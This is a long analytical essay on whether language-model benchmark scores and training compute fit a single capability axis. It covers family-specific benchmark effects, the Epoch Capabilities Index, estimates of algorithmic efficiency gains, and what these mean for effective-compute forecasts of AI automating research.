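MATH scores rose only in the two Qwen models, and by less than half of what the links imply. The two models with the largest gains on IFEval gained nothing in mathematics. One possible reason is that training on a benchmark's own prompts raises the score more than the ability, as with family B. The Qwen gains are also hard to interpret if Qwen2.5 had already been trained on MATH problems, since tuning might only make it better at reproducing memorized solutions.

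The hierarchy also depends on which groups the researchers include. When they added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the second and third factors kept their meaning and remained linked, although the link became weaker in the Llama groups (0.12 to 0.19). The first factor changed from general reasoning to a trade-off, with BBH and MMLU-Pro on one side and IFEval and MATH on the other. Jin and colleagues found it hard to argue for one version over the other because both fit about equally well. The small size of the added groups (65 and 94 models) could have contributed to the change.

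They describe the link from instruction following to mathematics as stable, but it looked less stable when they removed models that tuning had made worse than their base model. The hypotheses then fitted less well, and the link no longer had the same sign in all four groups. When the researchers applied the method to three mathematics subjects in MMLU, it also put college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics. These results make it risky to read the method's order as the order in which models acquire skills.

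The good fit for the original four groups does not test invariance either. Jin and colleagues assumed a shared set of loadings, restricted the analysis to the five common base models with similar subspaces, and then dropped Qwen2-7B because the other four fitted better without it. They say that their causal conclusions apply only to those four. In other groups, BBH predicted the first factor very well for Llama-2-7B (R² = 0.97) but no better than a constant for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

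### Pretraining compute and post-training

Jin and colleagues did a simpler analysis of the officially released models on the leaderboard that doesn't depend on the causal hierarchy. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute, plus a constant for post-trained models.

| Benchmark | R² of the fit | Effect of post-training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | −4.1 |
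| BBH | 0.57 | −1.7 |
| GPQA | 0.48 | −2.2 |
| MATH | 0.41 | +0.7 |
| IFEval | 0.36 | +12.8 |
| MuSR | 0.18 | +1.7 |

Knowledge and general reasoning follow pretraining compute most closely, while instruction following depends heavily on post-training. MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, follows neither. Hardy and colleagues found a similar division using parameter counts. A tenfold increase in parameters raised their general factor by 1.05 and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52. It raised no other benchmark's specific factor by more than 0.13.

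The average effect on MATH is small, but it varies widely between base models. Excluding versions specialised in mathematics, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B average 55%, compared with 29% for the base model. For Llama-3-8B, the figures are 11% and 5%. Jin and colleagues point out that people may choose Qwen more often when they want to improve mathematics, so the base models may not explain the whole difference. Either way, pretraining compute and a constant for each family would predict mathematics performance poorly without information about how developers had tuned the models.

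### Testing individual questions

Invariance can also fail within a single benchmark. On BBH, the 70-billion-parameter models OpenBuddy and Smaug differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction, according to *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026).

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether such differences follow family lines. They used answers to individual questions from Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models, and fitted

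chance of a correct answer = σ(ability + easiness of the question + family effect)

If invariance holds, the family effect is zero for every question. Psychologists call a nonzero effect differential item functioning. Ability here has between 8 and 128 dimensions, depending on how many improved predictions. This keeps a family from appearing to have an unfair advantage on geometry questions just because it is good at geometry.

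Zheng and Yang divided the models into two halves so that no uploader appeared in both. They used one half to select the 50% of questions with the smallest family effects, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They then ranked the models in the other half with this shorter test and compared the results with those from equally short tests made of random questions. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within 1 point of each other.

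| Benchmark | Pairs that changed order | Pairs that changed order with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the choice of questions often decided which of two close models scored higher. The family effects on individual questions were similar in the two halves, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.59, so they aren't just noise. Some of the extra changes in order are unrelated to family, because close pairs within the same family also changed order about 10 points more often than with random questions.

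The overall rankings hardly changed. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families switched order, and no family gained or lost consistently across benchmarks. If tenfold more compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, a 1-point gap corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.26. Such family effects can therefore overturn claims of small differences in efficiency, but they are unlikely to explain the tenfold differences in Ruan and colleagues' data.

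However, this test can detect only uneven advantages. If a developer's preparation helped equally on every question, the gain would appear as higher ability in the fitted equation, and dropping questions would not reveal it. Detecting such a gain requires questions that no developer could have prepared for, such as the arithmetic problems of any length that *Reasoning or Memorization?* generates automatically. Even these would test only one narrow part of mathematics.

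## How does the compute needed for a given capability change over time?

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same scores with less training compute. Under the single-axis claim, the best families' multiplier k should therefore rise over time, by the same proportion on every task and at every scale. To check this, researchers need a measure of capability that spans several years. No single benchmark provides one, because models soon go from scoring near zero to near the maximum.

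### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the method from the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues, who fitted this equation to 1,324 scores:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each benchmark has its own slope, and a benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply over a narrow range of capability. The fit doesn't use training compute or release dates, so researchers can study how capability relates to either without assuming the relationship in advance.

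The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link them. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | – | 50% |

Model A scores 50% on benchmark 1, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we can set to 0. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, which corresponds to a capability of 2 on a logistic curve with a slope of 1. B scores 27% on benchmark 2, so its capability is 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3. Model C scores 50% on benchmark 2, so its capability is also 3. The slopes of real benchmarks are unknown, and estimating them requires several models that have taken both benchmarks. The index covers only models with at least four scores.

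Only differences in capability are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units per year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

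A single capability number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores is 0.81. Capability also predicts METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, with an R² of 0.85. The individual benchmarks that had enough data predict that measure with a median R² of 0.62.

The equation's errors depend partly on the developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than the equation predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. This pattern fits the second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness".

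Human scores fit a single scale even less well. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A single capability number can't account for both patterns. A 2026 Bayesian extension of the index therefore scores every model, and each of nine groups of people, on four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and answering older question sets. These four abilities predict held-out scores much better than a single ability does.

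However, the estimates of the four abilities depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a series tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently. The assumption about releases also builds in some general progress, so the results are weak evidence about whether the four abilities naturally rise together.

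### Estimating the yearly gain in efficiency

To measure efficiency, Ho and colleagues related each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the slope, not the family multiplier in the single-axis claim, and b measures how good a developer's methods are. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Across three Llama families, k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 per year among the most capable models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. By this estimate, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly capability gain of 0.55 units, and greater compute accounts for the rest.

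The plausible range for the yearly factor is 1 (no gain) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. Llama 3.1 has a slope of only 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 in the two older families, and using it gives a yearly factor of 20. A lower slope raises the factor because greater compute then explains less of the observed progress, leaving more for better methods to explain, and because each unit of b corresponds to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it.

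They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama slopes, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Llama slopes, models with the highest b | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| One slope across all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Later models that match earlier ones with less compute | 10 | 2 to 400 |

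A slope fitted across all models is probably too steep, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The slope then includes some of the gains from methods, so the yearly factor comes out too low. For the same reason, the effects of compute and date are hard to separate in the regression. Matching models directly avoids fitting a slope, but it relies on very few models and can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to about 240-million-fold in a year.

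Uncounted compute is another problem. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's output, but developers often don't disclose distillation. When they included the models they knew to be distilled, the estimate fell slightly, to about 5.

Preparation for benchmarks could also be mistaken for greater efficiency. To check, Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published its own results with those on which none had. Models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first set, a difference that chance could easily produce. This suggests that developers aren't gaining much from preparing for particular benchmarks. But practice on mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions could raise scores on both sets, which wouldn't show up in this comparison.

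### Do the distances on the scale mean anything?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these distances come from the choice of curve.

In the invented example, the distance from A to B is twice the distance from B to C with a logistic curve, but only 1.65 times that distance with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fit the real data about equally well, so the scores don't show which distances are right. According to the essay, this choice hardly affects the overall picture, since a model's index correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank.

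The objection matters less for compute requirements than for claims about how fast capability is growing. The claim that a new model needed a sixth of an older model's compute requires only that the two be equally capable, and stretching part of the scale doesn't change which models are equal. However, Ho and colleagues' main estimate depends on distances along the scale, because they measured the slope on Llama models and applied it to the most capable models of each period, many of which were much stronger. If the scale is too stretched near the top, the estimated yearly factor will be too high.

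The essay also questions an apparent acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year. Reasoning models appeared later that year, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest. Adding such benchmarks could bias the shared scale towards the new models' strengths. The essay reports that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. This fits the explanation, but the essay describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

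### The best scores at each compute budget

Researchers can also study progress by measuring the highest scores models reach at a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The researchers used thousands of post-trained models from the leaderboard and tested about 2,400 more, released between April 2024 and March 2026.

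They assigned each model the pretraining compute of its base model. All models tuned from Llama-3-8B, for example, have the same compute but very different scores. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. They chose the curve that minimised a total penalty of 0.98 for every point by which a model exceeds it and 0.02 for every point by which a model falls short. Raising the curve slightly lowers the penalty by 0.98 per point for each model above it and adds 0.02 per point for each model below it, so the total is lowest when 98% of models are below.

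Using the highest score instead would make the result depend on a few outliers. One model tuned from Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, gets 83% on BBH and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The runners-up from the same base model get 36% and 8%. The highest score also tends to rise as people submit more models, even if nobody's methods improve.

The researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next.

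| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | Some early rise |
| BBH | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | Stable |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of the next period's models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a curve that was far too high would always pass, since the share can't exceed 100%, and one that was too low could pass with up to twice as many models above it as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so accounting for compute helped, but not dramatically.

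Successive periods also shared many base models, with between 113 and 197 models in each period derived from Llama-3-8B alone. The comparison therefore largely shows whether people got better at tuning existing base models, and is weaker evidence about whether developers can now pretrain equally good ones with less compute. The models that the researchers tested themselves provide better evidence because they include newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3. Almost all of these models' scores also fell below the old curves, with the main exceptions in mathematics.

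### Can compute set the ceiling?

Compute could determine the best attainable score on a task even if most models fall short of that score by different amounts. This claim is weaker than the single-axis claim because it doesn't predict how well a particular family will do. The results for BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR are consistent with the weaker claim, at least among open models over this short period.

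The attainable score at fixed pretraining compute rose over time in mathematics but hardly rose on MMLU-Pro. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also fitted the attainable score as a function of parameter count and date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems between the earliest and latest dates in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this growth comes from training models of the same size on more text, which takes more compute.

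Post-training is a likely reason for the difference. Base models already score close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose limits rose. Part of the rise could therefore reflect post-training compute that wasn't counted, rather than better use of compute.

Even a stable limit is only an estimate of what people have achieved so far, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a new training recipe could raise it. If many of the top models had been trained for the benchmarks, the limit would overstate what others can expect from the same compute.

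The stable limits are hard to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain. If every task benefited equally, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs should match one trained a year earlier with 6 × 10²⁴, and the limit should rise noticeably wherever the curve is steep. Differences between the samples may explain much of the conflict. Ho and colleagues followed the most capable models, including closed ones that benefited greatly from post-training, while Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied mostly small open models. Developers also often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, which could hide gains from better methods. But the results may also mean that recent gains were concentrated in certain skills, in which case no single multiplier would apply to every task.

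Zhang, Jin and colleagues found one sign of a dominant axis. They extracted three principal components, which explained about 95% of the variance, and fitted the same kind of limit to each. Only the first component's limit clearly rose with compute. The flat curves for the other two are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers didn't allow any curve to slope downwards, so a component that fell with compute would also have appeared flat.

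### Do better methods help equally at every scale?

A constant multiplier also requires a better method to save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this while trying to explain an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others that language models became about 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers first removed individual improvements from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements made little difference. A newer way of encoding word positions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a change to how the network rescales its internal values gave the largest reduction, a factor of 1.87.

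Multiplying the individual gains overstates their combined effect. Reverting four components together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although their separate results implied 3.55. Changing from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 that multiplication predicted. Including rough estimates from other research for better data, better tokenizers and networks that use only some of their parameters for each token brought the total gain to a factor of about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the earlier estimate.

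Gains that grow with scale could close most of this gap. In the scaling experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 |
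| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same methods would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

Dividing compute better between model size and training text reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If later scaling laws are right, models built on Kaplan and colleagues' advice are trained on too little text, and the shortage gets worse as compute grows. A formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues implies that following the newer advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. Nobody knows how closely developers followed either recommendation, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

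The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because the networks in the experiments were small. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the lines still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The direction of the trend is better supported than its size, and the direction alone rules out a constant multiplier between the two designs.

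Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that many past improvements to pretraining helped more when training used more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same point to argue against the common formula capability = A × training compute, where A is the quality of algorithms. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as a developer has enough compute to exploit them. The paper calls the evidence against the formula conclusive, which is too strong given how far researchers have had to extrapolate.

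A constant multiplier may still work for many comparisons between current families, because most current models are transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same exponent for their older and newer transformer recipes. A constant multiplier could also produce the pattern that Zhang, Jin and colleagues saw in mathematics, where the limit rose mainly at high compute. Weak models score near zero on hard mathematics problems, so their scores would barely change even if a better method doubled their effective compute.

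Data could matter more than network design, but Gundlach and colleagues did not test its effect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and open datasets from 2019 to 2025. They credit most of the gains to better data, but warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of the progress, and notes that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

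A developer who adds more science and mathematics to the training data can improve benchmark scores a lot, though more on some tasks than on others, without lowering the loss on ordinary web text. This may help explain why estimates based on benchmarks are higher than those based on loss. Gundlach and colleagues' total corresponds to a gain of about 2.1 times per year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 6.

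Some improvements may help smaller models more than larger ones. If the slopes of 0.12 for Llama 3.1 and 0.20 for Llama-2 are right, Llama 3.1's compute multiplier relative to Llama-2 shrinks by 60% with every tenfold increase in Llama 3.1's compute. This is the opposite of the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers and LSTMs. Each family has only about four models, so the difference in slopes could be noise. If it is real, the yearly gain in efficiency depends on the size of the model as well as the task, and extrapolating from small models would overestimate the gain for large ones.

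## What do the findings mean for forecasts based on effective compute?

Forecasters who use effective compute have to project how fast it will grow, then convert it into a share of tasks that AI can do. Differences between families are mainly a problem for the conversion, because it assigns the same abilities to any two models with the same effective compute.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

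Davidson's framework, which inspired later models, uses the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × FLOPs per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOPs and all of them at 10³⁶, where one effective FLOP is equivalent to one FLOP used with 2020 methods. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude. Part of the evidence was that language models looked likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others. Davidson expected a wider spread for economic tasks because they vary along many more dimensions. The framework therefore represents greater variety among tasks as a wider range on a single scale of effective compute.

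Davidson's median date for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks was 2043. According to AI Futures Project, updating his framework for the faster growth in compute and efficiency since his forecast moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*GATE* also starts from the largest training run, but adjusts it for the extra capability a model gains by computing for longer when it answers. The adjusted figure, C, determines the share of tasks that AI can automate:

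share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share at the start of the simulation, C₀ is the effective compute at which the share begins to rise, and T is the effective compute at which it reaches 100%. If f₀ is close to zero and T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in C adds about 25 percentage points to the share.

The paper's model assumes that tasks differ only in complexity and that AI always automates the simpler ones first. Economic incentives can change when tasks are automated, but not the order. The paper acknowledges the limitations of this simplification. A technique that makes models cheaper to run may not extend the range of tasks they can do, while a new architecture may open up new tasks without saving much on old ones. Important thresholds could therefore arrive earlier or later than a single index suggests.

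The model from AI Futures Project, last described in full in August 2026, focuses on AI research. It treats the share of coding tasks that AI can automate as a logistic function of effective compute. The curve's ceiling is above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that humans did better. The model tracks research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments, as a separate skill. Effective compute drives both coding and research taste, so the model is still compatible with the single-axis claim.

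The original version of the model used METR's measure of task length to set the effective compute needed for full coding automation. METR pointed out that changing one assumption, about how quickly the growth in task length accelerates, could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049. The August version therefore adds AI company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) as alternative measures.

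A simplified calculation shows how the uplift method works. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace a company's programmers when uplift reached 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

AI Futures Project also acknowledges a problem with the definition of effective compute. Software efficiency is the saving in compute at an equal level of capability, so it depends on how one measures capability. The forecasters write that the idea of training compute as a single scalar that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught", and their website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. In their model, however, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the index, so a single scalar still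 determines capability.

### Two families with equal effective compute

How wrong could a single axis be? Take two invented families, A and B, with the same effective compute as measured by the general factor, g. They differ in agentic skill, h. In units of the standard deviation between models, A has h = 0.25 and B has h = −0.25. Three quarters of tasks depend only on g. The remaining quarter, the agentic tasks, depend on g + h. For both groups of tasks,

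share automated = σ(2 × (capability − threshold))

The threshold is 0 in both groups, so AI can automate half of a group's tasks when the relevant capability is 0. It can automate 88% when that capability is one standard deviation higher.

| General factor g | Other tasks, A and B | Agentic tasks, A | Agentic tasks, B | All tasks, A | All tasks, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 18% | 8% | 14% | 11% |
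| 0 | 50% | 62% | 38% | 53% | 47% |
| 1 | 88% | 92% | 82% | 89% | 86% |

The overall gap is 6 points when AI can automate about half of all tasks and 3 points when g is one standard deviation higher or lower. The gap also depends on the steepness of the curve, which is set by the 2 in the formula. With a 1 in place of the 2, the 6-point gap would shrink to 3 points, and with a 4 it would grow to 12.

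METR's simpler model can convert these gaps into differences in effective compute. On agentic tasks, the distance from 38% to 62% along the logistic curve is the same as from 50% to 73%, which takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute in that model. The overall gap of 6 points corresponds to a factor of only 1.4 to 2.8. Davidson estimated that effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude per year without help from AI. At that rate, B would be 4 to 11 months behind A overall, but 1.3 to 3.7 years behind on agentic tasks.

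B's developer could respond by shifting effort from general training to agentic skill. The table shows what happens at g = 0 if this raises B's agentic skill to A's level, depending on how much its general factor falls.

| General factor given up | Other tasks, B | Agentic tasks, B | All tasks, B | A's overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 50% | 38% | 47% | 6 points |
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 53% | 0 points |
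| 0.05 | 48% | 60% | 51% | 2 points |
| 0.25 | 38% | 50% | 41% | 12 points |

If the shift doesn't lower the general factor, the gap disappears. If it lowers the general factor by more than about 0.12 standard deviations, B automates fewer tasks overall than before. A developer who mainly wanted to automate agentic work might still accept a drop of 0.25, because B would automate 50% of those tasks instead of 38%. In practice, a shift can cause large losses, as CodeLlama's did in general knowledge and common sense.

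### Do differences between developers average out?

One defense of the forecasts is that they concern the leading models as a group. If customers can choose between A and B, they can use A for agentic work, so B's weakness there hardly matters. A family that is better or worse at everything isn't a problem either, because the efficiency multiplier accounts for the difference, along with any uncounted post-training compute. This defense is an inference from how the forecasts work, not a published reply to the research on model families. Davidson comes closest to making it when he says the framework is a better fit for many narrow AIs working together than for one general AI.

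The trend at the frontier gives the defense some support. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its index has risen linearly, by 14 points per year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind models set records during that period. We would expect the trend to stay steady when the leading developer changes if developers' particular strengths mattered little to the overall pace.

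The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) gave a different reading in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection begun in 2024. When the results are broken down by company, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, the frontier followed whichever company was improving fastest, so the differences between developers didn't average out.

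This matters because forecasters have recently drawn large conclusions from one developer's progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest from AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As they summarise it, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with the most aggressive settings. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

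nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration might instead be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than it did at OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's efficiency rose faster for reasons that needn't compound, and a forecast that attributes the change to AI doing research will be too early. Outsiders can't easily settle this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

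### Does the multiplier hold for AI research?

Critics can object that researchers estimate efficiency multipliers from benchmarks or loss, while the forecasts depend most on how well models do AI research. The evidence on families suggests a more specific objection, that a family's multiplier for research may differ from its multiplier for benchmarks. No one has published the objection in quite that form, but it follows from results such as CodeLlama's, and *GATE* and AI Futures Project give similar warnings.

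Davidson's framework shows why an error there would be serious. In its simplest version, automating a share x of research tasks multiplies research output by at least 1 / (1 − x), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labour, Davidson's best guess for the strength of the bottlenecks raises this to 1 / (1 − x)³. If AI research consisted entirely of agentic tasks, family A would multiply its developer's research output by between 2.6 and 19, and family B by between 1.6 and 4. A 6-point difference in the overall share of automated tasks would conceal this completely. (Davidson's full model adds a further limit, the supply of computing power for experiments.)

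The effect could also compound, since faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A family's advantage in research skills would then matter much more than its small effect on an economy-wide average suggests.

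Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that benchmark scores are a poor predictor of how well models do research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success in companies' own research to the length implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index implied tasks 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

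These ratios are evidence against the conversion from benchmark scores to research ability, but not necessarily against a single axis. Real research may have a higher threshold and a flatter curve than tidy benchmark tasks. The two companies' ratios are also fairly similar, so they don't suggest that differences between families are the main cause. The evidence against a single axis would be stronger if two developers' models had equal index scores but very different results on the same research tasks.

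Naam thinks forecasters have overestimated what models can do in real research, while Lifland and colleagues think they themselves underestimated how much models speed it up. To reconcile their model with METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point on the index has recently sped up research by a larger factor than earlier points did. Both views could be right, since AI can save researchers a lot of time without completing long tasks alone. Either way, a benchmark index and a fixed curve were not enough to predict what AI would contribute to research.

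Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by measuring research directly, as the uplift method tries to do, but the measurements are still crude. When AI Futures Project estimated coding uplift in August, its sources included a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. The sources cover different people and dates, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A gap as large as the one between families A and B, at 2.6 and 1.6, would fit easily within the range of these estimates.
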